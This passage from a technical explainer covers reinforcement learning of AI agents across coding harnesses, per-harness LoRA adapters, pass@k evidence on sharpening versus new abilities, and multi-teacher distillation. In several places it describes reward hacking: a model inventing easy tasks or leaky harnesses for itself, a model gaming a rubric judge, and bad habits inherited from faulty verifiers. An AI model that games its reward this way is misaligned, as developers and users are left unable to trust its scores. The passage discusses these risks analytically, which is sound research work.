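| Failure in Claude Code | −0.58 | −1.00 |

If both harnesses shared a single group, the average OpenClaw attempt would receive +0.50 and the average Claude Code attempt −0.50, even though the model didn't choose its harness. These offsets would mostly cancel out over many attempts, since they apply to good and bad actions alike, but they would make each update noisier. Separate groups remove the offsets and give more weight to the rare successes in Claude Code, where the model has more to learn.

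Training across several harnesses helps most when they include the ones people will use. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the gain in Codex was more than four times as large after training in Codex, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw as after training in ZeroClaw alone.

An easier way to add variety is to change details of a harness at random. KAT-Coder's developers randomize tool names and inject faults during training to target the overfitting described in the previous section. Because the names change, the model has to read the tool definitions. If a command that reads `stats.py` sometimes fails, the model has to notice the error and try again. But the task must remain solvable, or an injected fault gives good work a bad reward, as a sandbox failure does.

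Randomizing tool names alone also leaves much of a harness unchanged, so a model trained in a simple loop still gets no practice with subagents or compaction.

MiniMax, which also trains for many harnesses, tested its M2.5 model on SWE-bench Verified in two coding products. M2.5 solved 79.7% of tasks in Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode, compared with 78.9% and 75.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. The scores don't show how much training across harnesses helped, since there is no version of M2.5 trained in just one. Opus's scores also differed between the two products by about as much as M2.5's.

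Training across harnesses can also make a model more efficient. In a multi-harness experiment by Hugging Face, the trained model made 31% fewer tool calls on tasks it could already solve. This restriction matters because a model that stops before finishing a task also makes fewer calls. Some of the skipped calls may have been useful tests, so the count alone doesn't show that the model works better.

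Training across many harnesses doesn't make up for a lack of basic skill. A model that rarely succeeds in any harness has few successes to learn from, as with the Qwen3-8B versions that Le and colleagues trained in four harnesses.

### One adapter for each harness

Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (November 2026) describes the opposite approach. The company used reinforcement learning to train three adapters for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, one each in Pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode. Each adapter is a small set of weights added to the model, and training changes only these weights.

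The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain 160,000 weights, or 0.64% as many. A user can load the Pi adapter for work in Pi and remove it afterwards, so specializing the model for one harness doesn't make it worse in others.

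According to a Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), Hugging Face's LoRA adapter for Qwen3.8-27B raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 39% to 55% in the Pi harness and cut average token use per task from 2,900 to 1,500. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (2026), gives a larger gain on SWE-bench Pro, from 39.2% to 64.7%. Because the agents ran real commands during training, the researchers used a plugin called safeagents to block harmful tool calls.

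The low starting score on Terminal-Bench may understate what the original model can do. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026), the announcement of another model based on Qwen3.8-27B, lists the original model at 73.0% on the same benchmark under its own test conditions. That is 18 points more than Hugging Face's model achieved with its adapter. An average of 2,900 tokens is very little for a terminal task, so Hugging Face may have tested the model with little or no reasoning. If so, a user who can allow longer attempts might gain more from changing the settings than from an adapter. The adapter still helps a user with a tight budget, because it raises the score with half the tokens.

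On SWE-bench Pro, the original model's score looks more normal. In imec's small sample of the benchmark, it solved 44% of tasks in Pi and at most 52% in any harness. The 64.7% reported for the adapter is well above both.

### Does an adapter work in other harnesses?

A higher score in Pi could mean that the adapter taught the model to use Pi's tools or to do better terminal work in general. The two-by-two comparison from the previous section would distinguish between these explanations. If the Pi adapter also added 16 points in OpenCode and Hermes Agent, separate adapters would be unnecessary.

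The headline scores don't resolve this question because they cover the Pi adapter only in Pi. If its gain carried over to OpenCode at the same rate as in the previous section's comparisons, the adapter would add roughly 4 to 9 points there.

Hugging Face also merged the three adapters into one "super adapter" for all three harnesses, according to 林. The simplest way to merge adapters is to average the changes they make:

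$$W' = W + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3\right)$$

If all three adapters make the model more likely to run the tests before it finishes, through similar changes to the weights, the average keeps this effect at full strength. If instead each adapter teaches a different edit format, the average keeps only a third of each change, and the formats may interfere with one another. The merged adapter's scores would therefore also indicate how much the three have in common.

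With merging, different teams can train adapters separately and add a new harness later. Joint training, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, needs all the harnesses at once, but the model can learn to tell them apart and use the right format in each.

An adapter may not help even in the harness it was trained for. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes a failed attempt to fine-tune a model for Pi. The developer found that the result depended heavily on which recordings were used, how the reasoning was formatted and the harness's interface. Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on recordings from another model.

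### Moving the harness's help into the weights

With an adapter, a model learns to use a harness better. The Harness-Zero method is instead meant to move the benefit of a specialized harness into the model's weights, so that the model depends less on the harness. It raised the success rate from 23.3% to 44.3%.

A specialized harness might remind the model to run the tests after every edit to `stats.py`. A model that has learned to do this would run them without the reminder, much as Composer 2.5 learned from hints that were later absent. The user then gets the benefit in any harness and doesn't have to pay for the extra instructions in every prompt. Training can't replace every kind of help, however. A model can learn when to search a codebase, but it still needs a tool that performs the search.

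Researchers can also train a model to improve the harness. *Harness-R1 Checkpoints* (ShaoShuai0605) describes a "harness engineer", a model trained by reinforcement learning to edit another model's harness. It first trained on the harness of an unmodified 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose weights stayed frozen, and then trained further with a fine-tuned version of that model as its target.

The second stage makes sense because the Harness-S experiment showed that a repair can help a model at first but limit its performance later. An engineer trained only on the original model might keep adding repairs that the fine-tuned model no longer needs.

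The announcement of Ornith-1.5, a family of open models, describes a method that goes further (Ornith, 2026). During reinforcement learning, the same model invents tasks, writes a harness for each and then attempts the tasks in those harnesses. The largest version, with 397 billion parameters, scored 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above the 85.0% listed for Claude Opus 4.8. We can't tell how much the custom harnesses contributed to this score without comparing it with that of a version trained on the same tasks in a fixed harness.

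Training both together makes credit assignment harder, because a failure can come from a poor harness or from poor work within a good one. The earlier example with 16 attempts shows one way to separate these causes. If the model had written both harnesses, comparing all 16 attempts would help judge the harnesses, because one led to six successes and the other to two. Comparing attempts within each group of eight would still be better for judging the individual attempts.

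A model that writes its own tasks and harnesses also has more ways to hack its reward. It could earn high rewards by inventing easy tasks or writing a harness that reveals part of the answer, so the verifier and the answers need to stay outside its control.

### What each approach costs

Harness Scaling doesn't require more attempts than training in a single harness. Bai and colleagues gave both methods 300 updates of 128 attempts each, on 32 GPUs for the larger model and 16 for the smaller one. Individual attempts can use more compute in the altered harnesses, since some of these add text to the prompt or require extra model calls to summarize the history. The engineering is manageable because their 18 harnesses are variations on a single loop. Training on a mixture of real products takes more work because each has its own message format, failures and release schedule.

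Training an adapter takes much less memory than training the whole model. Training all the weights of a model with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 432 gigabytes for a 27-billion-parameter model, not counting memory for the text being processed. With a hypothetical adapter of 100 million weights, the frozen model takes 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and training the adapter adds about 1.6. Compressing the frozen weights to four bits would cut the 54 gigabytes to about 14. This helps explain why 林 describes the method as suitable for consumer hardware.

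But an adapter doesn't greatly reduce the compute needed to generate attempts, which is large for long tasks, because the whole model still has to run. RadixArk trained its version of Qwen3.8-27B for 18 days on 144 H200 GPUs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours, with sessions of up to a million tokens. The model improved from 73.0% to 75.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 5.6% to 12.0% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.1. A developer who wanted separate adapters for three harnesses would have to generate three sets of attempts.

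Adapters also need maintenance. Each one is trained for a particular base model, so a new base model requires new adapters. A major change to the harness's tools could make an adapter less useful or even harmful, since the adapter may have reinforced behavior that no longer suits the tools.

### When each approach suits

Training across many harnesses suits a company that releases a model for other people to use, because it can't know which harnesses they will choose. The loss of 0.19 points in the plain harness suggests that the company would lose little performance by doing this. It also suits a product whose own harness changes often, since the model should work better with new versions of it.

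An adapter suits someone who uses an open model in one fairly stable harness and can't retrain the whole model. It is most useful when the model clearly has trouble with that harness, or when the user runs so many tasks that the tokens saved soon pay for the training. A company that owns both its harness and its model, like Cursor, can instead train all the weights for its product.

Some of the strongest models may need neither. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, examined tests by Ramp, a finance-software company, that compared models in their own harnesses with a generic one that offered only a command line. These were the largest and smallest losses:

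| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The index is a general measure of a model's ability. The two models with the highest index in the table lost almost nothing or gained, which supports micjm's argument. But GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, and one lost 9.8 points while the other lost 0.8. Ability alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model copes with an unfamiliar harness. Differences in training, or in how much each company's own harness helps, could explain the rest. Before paying for an adapter, a developer can run the same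 comparison with the intended model and harness, which costs far less than training.

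## Which abilities rise, which do not, and what carries over to other tasks

Reinforcement learning through a harness raises some abilities more than others. When Song and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model through Claude Code, its ClawGym-Bench score rose from 32.26 to 62.93 on software development tasks, but only from 38.75 to 47.84 on productivity and collaboration tasks.

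### Gains by type of task

It would be easy to conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves coding. Song and colleagues' other runs with the same model complicate this:

| Category | Claude Code: before and after | Gain through Claude Code | Gain through OpenClaw | Gain in the white-box loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 32.26 → 62.93 | 30.67 | 17.83 | 9.24 |
| Analysis and reasoning | 32.99 → 48.88 | 15.89 | 11.51 | 21.90 |
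| Planning and knowledge | 41.62 → 56.93 | 15.31 | 2.48 | 18.95 |
| Systems and automation | 33.06 → 45.59 | 12.53 | 12.20 | 17.43 |
| Content and domain work | 45.43 → 57.05 | 11.62 | 8.76 | 21.59 |
| Productivity and collaboration | 38.75 → 47.84 | 9.09 | 8.41 | 18.27 |

Software development gained the most through both products but the least in the white-box loop. Much of this is due to the starting scores. Before training, the model scored 46 to 48 on these tasks in OpenClaw and the white-box loop, but only 32 in Claude Code. So about half of the gain through Claude Code brought the model up to the level it already reached in the other two.

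A low starting score doesn't explain the small gain in productivity and collaboration. The model's final score was about 62 in both OpenClaw and the white-box loop, but 48 in Claude Code. Claude Code is built for programming, so its tools and instructions may be less suited to productivity and collaboration tasks.

The OpenClaw column counts only reinforcement learning, which followed a brief round of fine-tuning on recorded attempts. Fine-tuning added 14.66 points in planning and knowledge but 2.64 in software development, while reinforcement learning added 2.48 points in planning and knowledge and 17.83 in software development. This may be because a model can copy the form of a good plan from a recording but has to practice finding and correcting its own bugs.

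How uneven the gains are also depends on the model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained through Claude Code gained between 21 and 25 points in every category. Its average score before training was only 18.54, so learning to operate the harness probably helped in every category. Each category contains only a fraction of the benchmark's tasks, so differences of a few points between categories may be due to chance.

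### More reliable or more capable?

Comparing pass@1 and pass@k before and after training helps show whether a model has gained new abilities or become more reliable at tasks it already solved occasionally.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. Before training, the model solves the first in 5% of its attempts and never solves the second. Training raises the 5% to 60% but doesn't help with the second task. Pass@1 rises from 2.5% to 30%, while pass@64 barely changes, from about 48% to 50%, because the model could already solve the first task almost every time it had 64 attempts. Researchers call this sharpening. If training had also made the second task solvable, pass@64 would have risen clearly.

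Prominent studies of mathematics in 2025 found that reinforcement learning sharpened abilities models already had, because models without it matched the trained ones when given enough attempts. Agents might be different, because the text that models learn from contains few long sequences of tool calls.

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested this on 14 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only gone through pretraining, and the version its developer released after further training. The models attempted three sets of tool-use tasks up to 128 times each. The released versions usually did better with one attempt, but the base models often overtook them with more. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site:

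| Result of 128 attempts at a task | Base model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The released model was much more consistent, but it also had far more tasks that it never solved. The base model overtook it at about three attempts. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base version hadn't caught up on WebShop even after 128 attempts.

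This comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, and Oh and colleagues turned off the released models' extended reasoning. It therefore doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment does. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and averaged the scores (in percent) over five runs:

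| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO, adjusted sampling | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, adjusted sampling | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Ordinary PPO and GRPO raised pass@1 and lowered pass@128 in both games. Adjusted sampling makes the model's choices more random on tasks the model keeps failing and less random on tasks it usually solves. This recovered part of the loss in pass@128 and also improved pass@1, so some of the loss comes from how the trainer samples attempts and can be avoided.

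*What Broke & Why* describes how a model's developers canceled a planned longer training run because of this test's results. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the untrained model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. The developers caution that they didn't test methods designed for very long training, which other researchers say can expand a model's abilities.

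### Evidence for new abilities

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reached the opposite conclusion for some search tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, then gave the trained and untrained models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The hardest type of question needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the untrained model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. The two models were nearly tied when given one attempt, and the gap widened with more attempts, which is the opposite of the pattern sharpening produces.

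The evidence for expansion is weak, though. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one didn't, and failed one that the untrained one solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved 73 of the hard test questions. It and the model trained with reinforcement learning differed on ten questions, and the latter solved nine of them. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

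*KARL* (2026), a project on agents that answer questions from documents, also reports new abilities. After three rounds of training, the model scored higher with the best of two attempts than the original model did with the best of sixteen. Sharpening alone could produce this result. If training raises the success rate on a task from 5% to 50%, two attempts succeed at least once 75% of the time, compared with 56% for sixteen attempts before training. The trained model also solved some problems that the original had never solved, which is better evidence of new abilities.

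Cursor found that Composer 2's average performance and its best result in several attempts both rose during training (*Composer 2 Technical Report*). So the training didn't cause the kind of loss that Oh and colleagues measured, at least for the number of attempts Cursor used. But this doesn't rule out sharpening, which also raises the best result at a moderate number of attempts.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that training sharpens abilities a model already has, but may also add new behavior on tasks that are slightly too hard for it.

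The harness matters too. Yu and colleagues tested their model on the same everyday tasks in four harnesses, first after fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning in all four:

| Harness | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@3 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 36.2 → 45.1 | 52.1 → 55.9 |
| ZeroClaw | 44.5 → 48.5 | 66.5 → 67.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 → 20.9 | 24.2 → 27.8 |
| Codex | 21.1 → 32.5 | 35.4 → 51.5 |

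In ZeroClaw, pass@1 rose and pass@3 hardly changed, as expected from sharpening. In Codex, pass@3 rose by 16 points, but the model could already solve two-thirds of these tasks within three attempts in ZeroClaw. It probably learned to do in Codex much of what it could already do in ZeroClaw.

Oh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave base models a light harness with a simple prompt and lenient handling of tool calls. On one tool-use benchmark, the average pass@32 of eight base models rose from 15% to 49% without any training. Testing the base models without this harness would have made later training appear to create abilities they already had.

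### Why long tasks are harder to judge

In a long task, small improvements at each step can look like a new ability. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole job about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test of 64. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model completes the job 36% of the time.

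Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it does, because the model combines steps it can already do into solutions it didn't produce before. Those who favor the sharpening view reply that every step was already among the model's likely choices. For a user, the definition matters less than the difference between one success in 27,000 attempts and one in three.

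Pass@k has other weaknesses on long tasks:

- A model that solves a task 1% of the time still fails all of 64 attempts about half the time. "Never solved" may therefore only mean "rarely solved", and a hundred attempts at an hour-long task are expensive.
- Verifier errors add up. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, a model that can't do the task at all will appear to solve it at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time.
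- More attempts can't make up for too few steps. An agent that may search only once can't look up a director and then the director's nationality, however often it tries. Zhai and colleagues therefore vary the number of searches as well as the number of attempts.

Developers can also help a model solve tasks it never solves on its own. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes giving the model hints about what to inspect or check, without revealing the solution. This raised its success rate on previously unsolved tasks from zero to about 20%. The developers then keep the verified patch, have the model generate a new trajectory without the hints, and train on that trajectory. The model can thus learn from solutions it would probably not have found unaided.

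### Changes in working habits

Yu and colleagues also compared 100 of their model's trajectories from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after it. In ZeroClaw, the share of tool calls that went to the general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%. The model made more use of tools designed for particular services, such as email or a calendar, and its trajectories became slightly shorter.

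In Codex, they measured several habits directly:

| Habit | How Yu and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|
| Self-checking | After changing something, the model reads it back from the same service |
| Tool coverage | On tasks that need at least three services, the model uses all of them |
| Error recovery | After at least one failed command, the model still solves the task |

All three improved. For example, if a user asks the agent to create a task in a planner, the trained model is more likely to list the tasks afterwards and confirm that the new one is there. Such checks help explain why the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose so much more than the share it solved at least once.

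Error recovery remained the weakest ability that Yu and colleagues measured. They suspect that it is hard to learn from reinforcement learning alone and may need special training data. Their measure probably also contributes to the low score, because a model that handles an error perfectly but then fails the task for another reason doesn't count as having recovered. After training, the model solved only about a third of all tasks in Codex, so a high recovery rate was unlikely.

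A clearer measure would be to insert the same fault into otherwise identical attempts, much as KAT-Coder's developers do in training, and compare the success rates with and without it.

### What carries over to other work

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its performance on other kinds before and after the training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses this design, training agents in one text-based environment at a time and testing them in the others.

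Zhai and colleagues' search experiment also tested the model on mathematics. The model solved 84 of 100 problems at least once before training and 84 after, gaining three and losing three. Learning to search therefore neither helped nor harmed its mathematics. But the model had no tools in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model would search when it didn't need to.

Skills carry over better to similar work. Song and colleagues trained only on ClawGym tasks, but reinforcement learning also raised the score on PinchBench, a separate set of practical tasks, by 17.28 points in Claude Code and 11.71 in OpenClaw. Yu and colleagues tested their model on MCPAtlas, a benchmark of unfamiliar tools. Fine-tuning raised its score from 12.4% to 23.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.1%, a gain of only four tasks out of 89.

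The evidence on transfer from coding to terminal work is less direct. Composer 2 improved on Terminal-Bench, but its coding tasks already involved running shell commands, and its extra pretraining may also have helped. KAT-Coder's developers trained a separate model for terminal work instead of relying on transfer. Even so, their final model ranked second of five on SWE-Bench Pro and last on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Comparing different companies' models can't establish the cause, but it does show that a model can be relatively strong at coding and relatively weak at terminal work.

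High scores in many areas aren't evidence of transfer if the developer trained the model in each of them. MiniMax's M2.7 scored 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 77.8 on the search benchmark BrowseComp and 94.2 on a 2026 mathematics competition. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes separate collections of training data for coding, office work and reasoning. To test transfer clearly, MiniMax would have to leave one area out of training and measure how the model's score in that area changes.

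### What training may damage

The experiments by Song, Yu and Zhai scored task completion, so they wouldn't have detected a decline in ordinary conversation or creative writing. Cursor added rewards for communication and coding style when training Composer 2, which suggests that the task reward alone didn't produce a pleasant assistant.

This training may also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A pass-or-fail reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model expresses doubt or certainty, so it doesn't encourage honest uncertainty, though earlier training may preserve it. Greater consistency can also mislead users who run an agent several times and take matching results as a sign that the answer is right, because a sharpened model may repeat the same mistake.

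Supervised fine-tuning can do more damage than reinforcement learning. On the two-step search questions, Zhai and colleagues' fine-tuned model could no longer solve seven that the original could, and it solved only three that the original could not. Training on expert solutions may have made the model favor one way of searching and lose others that worked.

### Why developers train separate experts

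Some developers respond to these trade-offs by training several specialized models and then combining them. KAT-Coder's developers trained five, one each for software engineering, general tool use, terminal work, web coding and general knowledge. Reflection trained two for Beam, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this lets the company train and evaluate each model independently.

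With separate training, developers also avoid mixing very different kinds of attempts in one run. A coding attempt might take an hour and end with a test suite, while a conversation takes seconds and needs a judge to score it. In a combined run, developers would have to balance all the rewards at once, and any change for one field could affect the others.

The simplest way to combine experts is to average their weights. KAT-Coder's developers reject this as the main method because it often causes a see-saw effect, in which improving one field makes another worse. They instead use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the experts act as teachers for a single student model:

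1. Each expert solves tasks in its own field, and the student learns to copy the recordings. This "cold start" brings the student's behavior closer to that of the experts.
2. The student attempts new tasks itself.
3. For each task, the system selects the expert in that field and runs it on the student's trajectory. At every token, the expert calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible continuation.
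4. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's.
5. Where the two models' predictions have little in common, the trainer gives the expert's probabilities less weight or ignores them.

For one trajectory, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = \sum_t w_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the expert, $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $w_t$ is the weight from step 5. The inner sum, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability.

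Suppose the student has just edited `stats.py`. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to finishing immediately and 0.4 to running the tests, while the coding expert assigns 0.1 and 0.9. If each action is treated as a single token, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

Unlike GRPO, this method gives every token its own target, so the trainer doesn't have to work out which of a hundred actions deserves credit for one final reward. Because the student generates the trajectories, it gets corrections in situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

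Step 5 is needed because a long attempt can lead the student into situations unfamiliar to the expert, where the expert's predictions become unreliable. KAT-Coder's trainer compares each model's most likely tokens. If three of the top ten match, the overlap is 0.3. When the overlap stays too low for a set number of tokens, the trainer ignores the rest of the trajectory.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a simpler version with seven experts. The student starts as a model with general fine-tuning and attempts 512 tasks once each per update. The trainer uses the expert's probability only for the token the student chose. It turns off the verifiers at this stage, so the student is trained only to match the experts. Any bad habits an expert picked up from a faulty verifier could pass to the student, even though the student is never rewarded for them.

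### How much of each expert's gain survives

*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) measures how much of an expert's improvement the student recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{reference}}{\text{expert} - \text{reference}}$$

If the reference model scores 40, the expert 60 and the student 55, the student has recovered 75% of the expert's gain. KAT-Coder's developers don't publish scores for their separate experts, so we can't calculate this percentage for their model.

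*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) gives figures for a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. With experts of the same size, all four methods tested recovered about 95% to 98% of the gain. With 8-billion-parameter experts, the results on a suite of agent tasks diverged:

| Method | Recovery with 8B experts | Loss on other tasks, 1.7B experts | Loss on other tasks, 8B experts |
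|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.3% | 5.4 points | 14.8 points |
| Soft distillation | 93.0% | 4.1 points | 11.7 points |
| Multi-teacher distillation, offline | 78.9% | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Multi-teacher distillation, on-policy | 73.3% | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |

Copying the large experts' recordings gave the student nearly all of their gain but did much more damage to its other abilities. On-policy distillation recovered about three-quarters of the gain and largely preserved those abilities. This tradeoff is a reason to keep the copying stage short when the experts are much larger than the student. When the experts and student are the same size, on-policy distillation loses little of the gain. These results come from a very small student, so the exact percentages may not apply to models like KAT-Coder.

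An average score can also hide an expert whose skills transfer badly. *No Pain, More Gain* found uneven recovery across fields, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) looks for a recipe that transfers mathematics, coding and instruction-following evenly. One remedy is to merge the experts' weights to create the starting student, then apply distillation. In *No Pain, More Gain*, this improved recovery without extra training. But a higher-scoring starting model didn't always lead to a better final model, so developers have to test the whole process.

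According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier version of the student model as an additional teacher for abilities that no expert model covered, so that the student would not lose them.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning could help create such a gap, because a test suite can score thousands of attempts at a bug fix quickly and consistently, but there is no equivalent for a business strategy.

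Two further experiments by Song and colleagues fit this account. They trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model through Claude Code on tasks written in the style of two benchmarks. On OfficeQA, where each question about a collection of documents has a checkable answer, the model's score rose from 8.53 to 21.54. On JobBench-Easy, where the agent produces professional work from a mixture of files, it rose from 20.46 to 27.20, a gain about half as large. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, so the scoring method may not explain the difference in gains.

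The results by category, however, suggest that training can improve more than coding and mathematics. In the white-box loop, content and domain work gained 21.59 points, more than twice as much as software development. Many tasks that seem open-ended have parts that code can check, such as whether a report contains the right figures, and a rubric can cover some of the rest. Still, ClawGym's tasks are very different from running a project for several months. They are well-defined requests with a file or other result to inspect, and the scoring gives more weight to code checks than to rubrics.

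Showing that rubric rewards themselves narrow the gap is harder. A model can learn to get higher scores from a judge without doing better work, as the contract-answering model did. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model on the same open-ended tasks, one with rubric rewards and one without, and have human experts compare the results without knowing which copy produced them.

Rubrics also reward only what their writers thought to include. For a report on why a company's sales fell, a rubric can check that the agent used the correct figures and considered seasonal effects. But if the agent finds a cause nobody expected, it may get no credit for the most valuable part of the report.
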